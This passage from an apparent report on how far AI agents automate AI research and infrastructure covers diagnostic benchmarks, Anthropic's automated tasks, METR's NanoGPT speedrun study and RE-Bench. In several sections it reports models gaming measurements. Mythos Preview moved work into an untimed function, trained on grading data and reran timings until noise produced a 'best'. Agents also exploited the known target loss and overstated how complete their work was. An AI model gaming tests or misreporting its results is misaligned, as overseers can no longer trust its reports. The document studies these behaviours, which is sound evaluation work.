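| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8% | 22.2 |

Anthropic had first removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so these scores cover only the harder ones. Mythos Preview's 54.8% is therefore lower than its score on the full set would have been. For example, if Anthropic had started with 200 problems and Mythos Preview reliably solved 80 of them, 120 would remain. Solving 54.8% of those would bring its total to about 146, or 73% of the original set. The real numbers may be quite different.

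Mythos 5, the newer model, scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview. The filter makes this more surprising, because it removed the problems Mythos Preview was best at, but the gap could still be due to chance. If the models had attempted separate sets of problems, clearly distinguishing a 4.5-point gap from noise would have taken about 950 problems per model. The 12.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 would have taken about 120. Fewer problems are enough when both models attempt the same ones.

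Model 2 has this lead even though it is barely ahead on general ability. Anthropic measures general ability with its own version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the usual range of general skills because the model was meant for internal work. If he's right, a company can improve a model's engineering a good deal without raising its general scores to match.

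In September, Anthropic ran the test again on a slightly larger set of problems. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower, and Mythos 5 was somewhat further behind. Anthropic doesn't think the extra problems changed the scores much, but says the results are not directly comparable with those from August. Model 2 is a different model from Mythos 5.1, so the two rounds can't be merged into one ranking.

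Here too the order differs from the general index, where Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 160.7 and Mythos 5 159.5, though those differences are well within the index's margins of error. Anthropic's staff also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, so the company suspects that the benchmark is slightly unfair to the newer model. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same token budget (a limit on how much text a model can process), though Anthropic doesn't believe this lowered the model's score by much. METR's kernel study is a reason for some caution about that, because a better agent and a larger budget changed the results a lot in that study.

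These scores no longer reflect the strongest models. Anthropic released a stronger one, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduces it as the world's most powerful.

### What the 85% mark means

Anthropic uses CoBench as evidence when applying its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. One condition that would trigger stricter measures is a model that could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic reasons that such a model would score at least 85% on CoBench, and perhaps much more. Mythos 5.1 scores below 85%, which the company counts as evidence that the model can't replace these employees.

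If the 85% figure is about right, a low score is evidence against replacement, but a high score would not prove that a model could do the whole job. Model 2 failed on 37.2% of the problems. To reach 85%, it would have to cut its failures by about 60%, to 15% of the problems.

The 85% mark is a judgement, and it is hard to say whether it's a good one. In one sense the staff scored 100%, since Anthropic only included problems that they solved. But they may have had days to work on a problem, colleagues to ask and live machines to experiment on. The fair comparison would be with engineers who had never seen the problem and worked from the same snapshot in a fixed amount of time. The mark would be sensible if those engineers scored 90%, but too strict if they scored 60%, because Model 2 would already be as good as they are.

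The 85% mark also depends on keeping the problems the same. Suppose a future model solves 90% of the current set, and Anthropic then removes the problems that model solves reliably, as it did with Mythos Preview. The same model could score far below 85% on the remaining problems. Refreshing a benchmark is good practice because old problems stop distinguishing between strong models, but Anthropic would have to set a new mark each time.

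A model also does not have to replace anyone to be very useful. Say an engineer needs *D* hours to diagnose a problem alone and *c* hours to check a model's diagnosis, which is right with probability *p*. If the engineer always checks the model's answer first and starts from scratch when it is wrong, the average time is

$$\text{average time} = c + (1-p)\,D$$

At Model 2's score of 62.8%, a problem that takes someone eight hours to solve alone would take about four hours on average using the model, if checking its answer took one hour. If checking took four hours, the average would rise to seven, and the model would hardly be worth using. Checking time matters about as much as the model's accuracy.

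Anthropic relies less on CoBench than on its staff's experience of using its models. The most important factor in its decision about Mythos 5.1 was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff. The company no longer gives much weight to its older automated tasks, on which recent models beat the best human results. It says it is less confident in its overall assessment than before, partly for that reason and partly because it sees early signs that AI may be speeding up its research.

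### Can outsiders trust a private test?

Public benchmarks leak into training data, and a model trained on a description of a bug and its fix can name the cause without investigating. CoBench's problems are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can post the answers online. Anthropic would still spoil the test if it trained a model on its own later code or messages, which contain the fixes.

Because the problems and answers are secret, outsiders can't look for the kind of flaw that researchers kept finding in KernelBench. If they had both, they could check whether some snapshots give the cause away, whether others lack the evidence needed to find it, and how often the grader is wrong.

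Grading errors could distort the scores in two ways. If the grader fails a share *r* of the correct answers and passes a share *a* of the wrong ones, a model that is really right with probability *p* will score

$$\text{score} = p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,a$$

If CoBench's grader were as accurate as SREGym's, with 5% errors in each direction, Model 2's 62.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 64%. Even a perfect model would score only 95% with that grader, which is one reason not to set the mark at 100%. A lenient grader would distort the score much more. If it accepted every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, perhaps because they described a symptom convincingly, a true rate of 47% would produce a score of about 63%.

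The engineers' answer could also be wrong or incomplete. For example, the successful restart on Aurora did not prove that the replaced node was at fault. If a benchmark listed that guess as the root cause, it would penalise a model that found the real cause.

METR, an outside evaluator, briefly tested Mythos 5.1 on its own tasks. It also reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research, with access to a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

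However, readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

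### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is a similar but smaller test that OpenAI built from 20 of its own research and engineering problems. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the relevant code and files from the affected run and has one attempt to explain the cause of a problem, such as an unexpected slowdown or a strange training metric.

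OpenAI's 2025 models solved very few of the problems. These results are too old to be a good guide to current models, but they suggest that the problems were hard in a way that ordinary coding tests were not. By then, a model could fix many bugs in public software and still fail to explain why a training run had gone wrong.

The test has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points. A model with an even chance of solving each problem would, 95% of the time, score between 30% and 70%. The test can therefore detect a large jump in ability, such as from almost nothing to half the problems, but not the modest differences between one release and the next. Scores on CoBench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A are not comparable, because the two companies chose their problems differently and give the models different material.

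### Where the models fall short in daily use

Anthropic also collected cases in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than the company would expect from a skilled human researcher. The main problems were that the model often stated guesses as fact when it could easily have checked them, made its work sound more complete than it was, failed to verify important claims, or ignored key instructions. It also made some strategic mistakes, such as repeating an action that wasn't working.

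These habits make a model's diagnosis slower to check. An engineer who reads "the network is healthy" needs to know whether the model looked at the network or assumed it was healthy. If the engineer can't tell, they have to check every claim in the answer and lose most of the time saved.

Other tests had similar results. Sebin and colleagues found that faulty checking was the strongest predictor of failure in simulated outages. When Anthropic tested factual recall without references, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Reviewers in Anthropic's biology tests found that the model tended to build on the user's framing instead of questioning it. If a model did the same in an engineering investigation, a bug report that blamed the wrong component would easily mislead it.

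Anthropic says the weaknesses are milder than in some earlier models. Reckless actions have become less common, partly because the models behave better and partly because the company has tightened controls on tools that can destroy data. The most common kind that remains is Claude destroying its own work.

A collection of failures can't show how often the model fails, because nobody counted the successes in the same way. Anthropic published three excerpts as examples of Mythos Preview's shortcomings when it introduced the model in April, but in September it described shortcomings only in general terms, so readers have less detail than before.

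Mowshowitz is more optimistic about the models' abilities, based on the same kind of evidence. He argues that the failures Anthropic reports are no worse than one would expect from a junior employee, and that Claude already does tasks that used to take up much of engineers' time. Both conclusions can be true, because the policy concerns replacing the entire research staff, and a model could take over a lot of junior work long before it could replace everyone.

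Newer models still make errors of judgement. In a biology exercise quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how novel a small variation on existing work was. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of the six top its capabilities index. Epoch's work differs from running a training cluster, but Epoch does not sell AI models and has no stake in the results.

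### The rest of the job

Both companies' tests begin after someone has decided that there is a problem worth investigating, which can be the hardest part of the work. SmolLM3's seed bug, for instance, showed up only as disappointing scores. If Hugging Face had made a benchmark problem of it by telling a model to explain those scores, the model would not have had to decide whether they needed investigating.

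CoBench uses only solved problems, so it also leaves out faults that were never diagnosed. Some disappear after a restart, and some are too minor for anyone to investigate. Engineers investigate others without finding the cause, and a better investigator would be most valuable on those. A high score would show that a model can find the causes Anthropic's engineers found, but the benchmark can't credit it for finding any they missed.

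Someone has to repair the fault and also decide whether the results produced while it was present are usable. In the invented example of the index file, the repair is a small code change and the run can then resume. If the fault had also shuffled the data wrongly, the engineers would have to choose between continuing with a slightly damaged model and discarding two days of work on thousands of GPUs. Neither benchmark requires a model to make that choice.

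## Can agents make a whole training run faster?

Agents have made one small, unoptimised training program about 70 times as fast. In a July 2026 test by METR, the best agent saved only about 1.5% of the time on a run that people had been speeding up for almost two years. Most of the gap comes from how optimised the code already was when the agents started.

### Faster parts and faster runs

The length of a training run depends on how many steps it needs, how long each step takes and how much time it loses to failures, restarts and pauses:

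$$\text{run time} = \text{steps} \times \text{time per step} + \text{lost time}$$

A training step, like a complete model, speeds up by much less than the kernel inside it. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, of which 25 go to attention. If an agent makes the attention kernel three times as fast, the step takes about 83 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.2. Even an attention kernel that took no time at all would leave a step of 75 milliseconds, so no amount of work on that kernel can raise the speedup above 1.33. If a part takes up a share *f* of the step and becomes *s* times as fast, then

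$$\text{speedup of the step} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. It can overestimate the speedup in distributed training, because GPUs often exchange data while they compute. If the attention kernel runs during a 20-millisecond transfer, cutting its time to 8 milliseconds may leave the GPU waiting 12 milliseconds for the transfer to end.

Lost time reduces the overall speedup further. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, of which 16.9 days (77%) went into steps that contributed to the final model. Making every step 1.2 times as fast would have cut those 16.9 days to 14.1. If the other 5 days had stayed the same, the run would have taken 19.1 days, a speedup of 1.15 times.

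A change can also affect how many steps a run needs. A less precise number format might cut the time per step by 10% but require 12% more steps to reach the same loss, which would make the run slightly slower. A better optimizer might reduce the number of steps without making each one faster. A test that times a whole run therefore rewards research as well as infrastructure work.

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating text, because the model has to write many attempts at each task before it can learn from their scores. Faster inference therefore speeds up this kind of training. In Oliaro and colleagues' tests, agents made inference for a complete model at most 1.25 times as fast. If generation takes 70% of the time, that speedup would make the whole reinforcement learning stage 1.16 times as fast.

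### Anthropic's automated tasks

Anthropic built a suite of tasks in which a model has to improve machine-learning code or write a program from scratch. The company used it as a "rule-out" test, because a model that failed these tasks could hardly be good enough to speed up AI research dramatically.

In the kernel task, the model rewrites low-level code to make it run faster. In the training task, it speeds up a program that trains a small language model on a CPU, so the task doesn't test GPU kernels or communication between GPUs. The other tasks include forecasting a series of numbers, training a four-legged robot to move, and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

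For each task, Anthropic estimated how many hours of skilled human work a given score represents. The table compares those estimates with the scores of four Claude models, released between late 2025 and June 2026:

| Task | Estimated human effort | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (best speedup) | 4× = 1 hour, 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× | 431× |
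| Training a small model (average speedup) | 4× = 4 to 8 hours | 16.45× | 30.75× | 60.81× | 69.61× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Four-legged robot (best score) | 12 = 4 hours | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 | 29.54 |
| Compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 85.3% |

Scores on the training task rose fastest. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reached a speedup of 3.95×, just below the 4× of an expert's reference solution. Thirteen months later, Mythos 5 reached 69.61×.

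Anthropic's scale for the training task has only one mark, at 4×, so converting 69.61× into hours of human work would require extrapolation. That would be a mistake because speedups can take much longer to achieve as the code gets faster. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person needs about 8 hours to reach 200× and 40 hours to reach 300×, so the last 32 hours make the code only 1.5 times as fast. Nobody has published how far a person would get on the training task in a week.

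The scores also depend on factors other than a model's skill, such as the type of processor. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its earlier runs of the training task had used whatever type the cloud service assigned. It repeated the test on one fixed type, with about 30 attempts per model, and the table uses those results. Most scores went up, in one case by 59%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic has published averages of 51.91, 42.42 and 60.81 at different times. Small differences between models in the older reports are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but the rise from about 4 to about 70 is far too large for the processor to explain.

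Results also depend on how persistently an agent keeps optimising. Opus 4.8 scored 32.64 in the repeated test, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 50.67. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one further round of optimisation and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. On the kernel task, an experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best speedup from 190× to 427×.

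### Why the company stopped running them

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed the thresholds on most of the tasks. Anthropic said the suite was no longer useful for ruling anything out and that the company would discontinue it. Anthropic kept publishing scores for comparison for several more months, and Mythos 5 passed every threshold in the table except the one for the compiler task. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic did not run the tasks.

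A pass, like a high score on CoBench, doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. The report that gave Opus 4.6's scores also described many real research and engineering tasks at Anthropic that the model had failed, though an entry-level researcher would have found them straightforward. The tasks in the suite come with a clear goal, a working program and a score the model can check, and much of the staff's work has none of these.

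### Cheating and lucky timings

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview cheated on the suite in two ways the company had not seen in these tests before. In the training task, the harness timed one function but called another before starting the clock. The model moved the real work into the untimed function, so the timed one only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, the model found the grader's scoring data and trained its forecasting model on them.

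Anthropic checks every transcript for problems like these. It excluded the invalid attempts from the scores, and people reviewed every attempt that set a top score, so the published speedups probably don't come from these two tricks.

When a program is already fast, an agent may report random variation in its timing as an improvement. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

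That result was about two standard deviations better than average. If the timings followed a normal distribution, 160 repeats of the same code would produce at least one result that good more than 95% of the time. The apparent gain was 1.4%, almost the same as the largest gain METR could confirm on the NanoGPT speedrun. An error of that size can account for the entire measured gain on well-tuned code, though it hardly matters for a 70-fold speedup.

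### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The clock stops when the model's loss reaches 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text it has not trained on. The GPUs and the target stay the same, but contestants may change almost anything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer, the kernels and the data loading.

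Each accepted improvement becomes a new record and the starting point for the next one. The contest began in May 2024 with a run of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, contestants had set 82 records and reduced the time to under 90 seconds. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

Because machines differ in speed, a contestant times the old and new programs on the same machine, and the maintainer subtracts the difference from the official record. In one case, a contestant measured 86.74 seconds for the old program and 86.22 for the new one, a saving of 0.52 seconds, so the official time fell from 86.10 to 85.58. With savings this small, contestants have to average many runs and show that the model still reliably reaches the target loss.

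The speedrun is useful for testing agents because the starting code is already good. An agent can't get a large speedup by correcting a wrong number format, since somebody will have fixed that before. But the contest is much smaller than a commercial training run. It uses eight GPUs, which fit in one server, and a run lasts a minute and a half, so it needs no checkpoints or recovery from failed hardware.

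### How the expenditure horizon works

METR wanted to compare agents with people on code like this, counting the cost of the experiments as well as the model. It used a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The measure assumes that agents make fast early progress and then slow down more than people do. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, but starting a second agent achieves little because it can reach only the branches the first has already picked. People pick more slowly but can climb to higher branches.

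To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and gave a total improvement of 9.8%, or 14.5 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind each record from the code and discussions. Its estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR corrected them. The corrected average since early 2025 was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

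This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year that METR did not assign to any record. That is almost a third of the 1,650 hours METR estimates for all 82 records by 38 contributors. Some records also build on published research that took other people a long time. Omitting this time understates the work behind human progress, which makes the agents look worse by comparison.

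METR gave each of six models one long run. The starting point was record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had four servers with eight H100 GPUs each, up to $10,000 for the model and the GPUs together, and about five days. It could run experiments in parallel and time its versions as often as it liked. The harness kept prompting it to continue, because agents tend to declare themselves finished early.

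METR had to add safeguards to the task after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions. The agent can edit only the model and the training loop. A protected program controls the clock, checks that the model has not been trained in advance, and calculates the loss from the model's predictions instead of accepting a figure from the agent's code.

After the runs ended, METR took at least 40 more timings of every version that an agent had reported as an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had reported progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared on re-testing, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest.

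An agent's horizon *H* is the point where the improvement it has achieved matches what the same money would buy from people. If *c* is the human cost of a 1% improvement and *g*(*H*) is the agent's improvement, in per cent, after spending *H*, then

$$H = c \times g(H)$$

After spending $3,300, Opus 4.8 had cut the running time by about 1.32%, or 1.1 seconds of an 85.56-second run. People would be expected to do equally well for that money, at a rate of $2,500 per 1% improvement. With $10,000, people would be expected to achieve 4%, but Opus 4.8 finished at about 1.5%.

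METR also calculated the horizons of the two leading models for a lower and a higher human cost:

| Model | Confirmed improvement | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures vary widely, and the order of the models changes in the first case. The improvement at the crossing point varies less. For Opus 4.8, it is 1.32% at the middle human cost and 1.44% at the high one, so quadrupling the human cost mostly raises the dollar figure for about the same saving, roughly a second of training time. But at the low estimate of human cost, the agents lose their advantage almost immediately.

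Agents had already contributed to the speedrun before record 78, so some of the improvements easiest for an agent to find may already have been made. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for about 18 records, mostly using one GPU at a time, and told METR that ideas were harder to get than compute. A more economical setup would cut the agents' cost, but METR doubts that it would help them find much larger improvements.

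A model that remembers later records from its training data could appear to discover them. In earlier runs that METR started from record 12, from November 2024, Opus 4.7 recalled techniques from later records and began applying them. METR left those runs out of its results. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of them knew any.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, and their horizons may well be longer. Opus 4.8's score on Anthropic's training task was less than half of Mythos 5's, although Opus 4.8 tended to stop early, which would have mattered less in METR's harness. If a future agent beats people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the measure will no longer apply. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would be full automation under many definitions.

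### What the agents changed

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made and would have accepted about 70% of them. Some of the rejected changes had produced large gains, so the acceptable ones accounted for a smaller share of the speedup, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Counting only acceptable changes, Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about 0.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would charge about $2,250 for the same progress as Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for the same progress as GPT-5.5. Each agent had a budget of up to $10,000.

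The maintainer's favourite was an infrastructure improvement by GPT-5.5. The agent timed each step, noticed that loading data was slowing training, and rewrote the data-loading code, which saved about 0.4%. Opus 4.8's most valuable change was to the training schedule, where it gave a larger share of the steps to the final stage, in which the model trains on longer texts. The model reached the target about 60 steps sooner as a result.

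Most of the rejected changes exploited the fact that the run ends at a known target loss. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saved arithmetic in the last few steps, but it works only if the exact end point is known in advance. Opus 4.8 let training continue past the end of its schedule until the loss reached the target. METR treats such changes as a mild form of reward hacking, though the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

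Much of the agents' effort went into adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them new combinations of a few numbers. The maintainer would accept many of these adjustments but considered them less useful for training other models than the changes people usually contribute. People are also running out of large improvements to find, and a fair comparison would account for that.

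METR tested the agents working alone, so neither the horizon nor the maintainer's review measures how well an experienced contributor could do by using an agent to write code and run experiments. The two together might do better than either could separately.

### From 70 times to 1.5%

The two results are easier to compare as 1% gains. Making a program four times as fast is equivalent to cutting its running time by 1% about 138 times in a row. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs 4 to 8 hours to make its small training program four times as fast, or about 2 to 3.5 minutes for each 1%. METR estimates 16 hours for each 1% on the speedrun. Both estimates are rough, but a 1% gain seems to take people several hundred times as much effort on the speedrun's tuned program.

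Gains come easily at first because a few standard techniques account for most of them, and their effects multiply. For example, a training program might use only one of a processor's eight cores, handle one number at a time and store every number in twice as many bytes as it needs. Using all the cores could make it eight times as fast, handling four numbers at once could multiply its speed by another four, and halving the data could double it again, for a total speedup of 64×. Textbooks on fast code describe all three techniques. An agent that knows them and can test its work should do very well, but it can apply each only once.

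The speedrun went through the same change. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost people about $200 before record 19, when they were mostly adopting techniques that others had already developed, and has cost them about $2,500 since then.

In July 2026, Anthropic published scores for a harder version of its training task that starts from code someone has already optimised. Mythos 5's speedup fell from 69.61 on the easy version to 8.36 on the hard one, and Opus 5's fell from 68.54 to 14.19. The hard version also has a more neutral prompt, which may explain part of the drop. The two models' speedups were nearly equal on the easy version, but Opus 5's was well ahead on the hard one.

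A 14× speedup over optimised code is still large. If the starting code was the expert's 4× solution, which Anthropic does not say, Opus 5's version would be about 57 times as fast as the original program. In that case, the expert found only a small part of the available speedup, as one might expect from a single day's work. The speedrun's starting code, by contrast, reflected more than a thousand hours of work by dozens of people.

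Results on large models fall in between. The rise in utilisation that Fan and colleagues' agent achieved, from 36% to 46%, is a speedup of 1.28:

| Starting point | Best speedup by an agent |
|---|---|
| Small training program on a CPU, not yet optimised | 69.61 |
| The same task, starting from optimised code | 14.19 |
| 70-billion-parameter model with Nvidia's published settings | 1.28 |
| NanoGPT speedrun after 78 records | about 1.015 |

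The agents, hardware and budgets all differ, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the quality of the starting code. But large runs don't have room for a 70-fold speedup. Beam trained at 21% utilisation in steady state. Even with every chip running at its full rated speed, the same computation would have been only 4.8 times as fast. A larger gain would require a different computation, such as a model that learns more from each step.

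Beam's pretraining used about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so even a 1% saving would have been about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 at $2 an hour. That is more than six times the full budget of one of METR's agents. The saving depends on the improvement carrying over from a small model to a large one, which METR did not test. Freezing part of a model just before it reaches a loss of 3.28 would not carry over, because a large run does not end at a set loss.

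## Is infrastructure work being automated faster than research reasoning?

In general, infrastructure work is probably not being automated faster than research reasoning. Agents do best on tasks that can be scored quickly and exactly, which includes a lot of infrastructure work. They seem to improve about as quickly on research tasks that can be scored the same way, and they still struggle with infrastructure faults that don't provide such feedback. The evidence is limited because few tests cover both kinds of work, and most of those mix the two.

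### What "faster" could mean

"Faster" could mean a higher rate of improvement on a common scale, such as METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long people need to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. That figure covers a mixture of tasks, so comparing rates would require a separate doubling time for each kind of work. If the horizon doubled every three months for infrastructure work and every six months for research reasoning, it would grow 16-fold and 4-fold, respectively, in a year.

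Agents can perform better relative to experts in infrastructure work than in research reasoning without improving at it any faster. Suppose agents can handle 16-hour infrastructure tasks but only 2-hour research tasks, and both task lengths double every four months. Agents would then be able to handle 16-hour research tasks a year later.

"Faster" could also mean that agents reach the top scores on infrastructure tests sooner. How soon they do depends on how the test designers set the maximum score, and partly on the physical limits of the hardware. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that work on kernels and communication stops producing gains once the code reaches those limits, while a better training algorithm improves every later run.

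The published results mostly allow a comparison of levels. They also show when some tests saturated, but they give little information about rates.

Anthropic's automated tasks come closest to a common scale over time because they include estimates of human effort. The kernel task is infrastructure work, while the forecasting task is closer to research because it involves choosing and testing a method. Each has a threshold that represents an estimated 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview passed both thresholds. Opus 4.6 fell short of both, though it passed the kernel threshold when given an experimental scaffold. Automation of kernel work may therefore have been slightly ahead, but these two tasks don't suggest a large difference in the rate of automation.

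### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, covers both infrastructure work and research reasoning, and has a human baseline. Each of its seven tasks provides a poor but working solution and a numerical score to improve. METR scaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

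By this report's definitions, two of the tasks are infrastructure work and four are mostly research:

| Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Make a GPU kernel faster | Infrastructure |
| Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing its result | Infrastructure |
| Repair a model with a scrambled embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into numbers) | Both |
| Predict the best settings for a large run from much smaller ones | Research |
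| Build a language model without using division or exponentials | Research |
| Fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, to answer questions | Research |
| Get a language model to solve programming problems in Rust by improving its scaffold | Research |

The comparison with experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. On the kernel task, one agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. This was an early sign that the automation of infrastructure work might be further along than that of research reasoning, but it came from a single task.

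METR has since run many newer models on the same tasks and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports average success rates of 9% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19% for Claude Opus 4, 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, however, the rate fell from 38% for GPT-5 to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

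An average doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Opus 4.5 would score 62% if it always succeeded at the two infrastructure tasks and succeeded at the other five 47% of the time, or if it succeeded at the infrastructure tasks half the time and at the others 67% of the time. Opus 4.6's 97% leaves little room for a difference between the two kinds of task. Even if all its failures were on one task, it would still have succeeded at that task about 82% of the time, assuming METR made equal numbers of attempts at each.

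By February 2026, agents could do both kinds of RE-Bench task almost every time. But even the research tasks come with a clear goal and a numerical score, and none requires the agent to decide which question is worth asking.

### METR's tests of Mythos 5.1

The best evidence for a comparison that includes less clearly defined research is METR's preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning. It also used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks.

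METR ran three tests of its own. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning with a set of human-rated arguments.

Mythos 5.1 generally did better than the public models on these tests. It was markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun, and METR considered this result consistent with faster progress than the previous trend in some skills relevant to AI research. The model was still below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, which METR noted require the most judgement and open-ended reasoning of the tests. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model's weaknesses.

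The speedrun isn't purely an infrastructure task, so these results don't clearly show that infrastructure work is ahead. Contestants can save time with a faster kernel or a better training schedule, and Opus 4.8's most valuable change in METR's July test was to the schedule. The three tests differ more clearly in the feedback available to the agent. An agent in the speedrun can time its program and measure the loss as often as its budget allows, while an agent writing a research report has no comparable way to check whether the report is good.

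METR made the same distinction. It concluded that Mythos 5.1, like other leading models, is especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. METR tentatively thinks that feedback in much of real AI research is sparser and more expensive than in the tests. Researchers have to predict what an experiment will show before running it, and often have to invent a way to measure progress. METR therefore judged that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

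In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results for newer public models. Some of the tasks again depended on judgement, including one in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

### Who found what in the speedrun

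The public history of the NanoGPT speedrun lets researchers examine individual ideas. METR used Claude Code to help classify the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast.

METR sorted the ideas by origin. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or software library, adapted ideas changed existing work substantially, and invented ideas originated in the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so imported ideas account for a little over half of the total on a logarithmic scale and invented ideas for about a seventh. One of the first 20 records was an invention (the Muon optimizer), compared with a third of the later records.

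The records also cover several layers of the software. Early contestants mostly changed the model's architecture. Those in the middle period worked more on attention and on dividing the work between GPUs, and later contestants worked more on optimizers and kernels. As the contest went on, people needed to do both infrastructure work and research, often alternating between the two. One early infrastructure change, a move to a new PyTorch tool for writing attention code, made training 30% faster on its own.

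Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

| Agent | Contribution | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Improved distributed training and changed how some layers connect | Both |
| Locus | Combined several operations into one kernel | Infrastructure |
| Aster | Improved how kernels access memory | Infrastructure |
| Station | Raised the minimum learning rate and trained on short texts first | Research |

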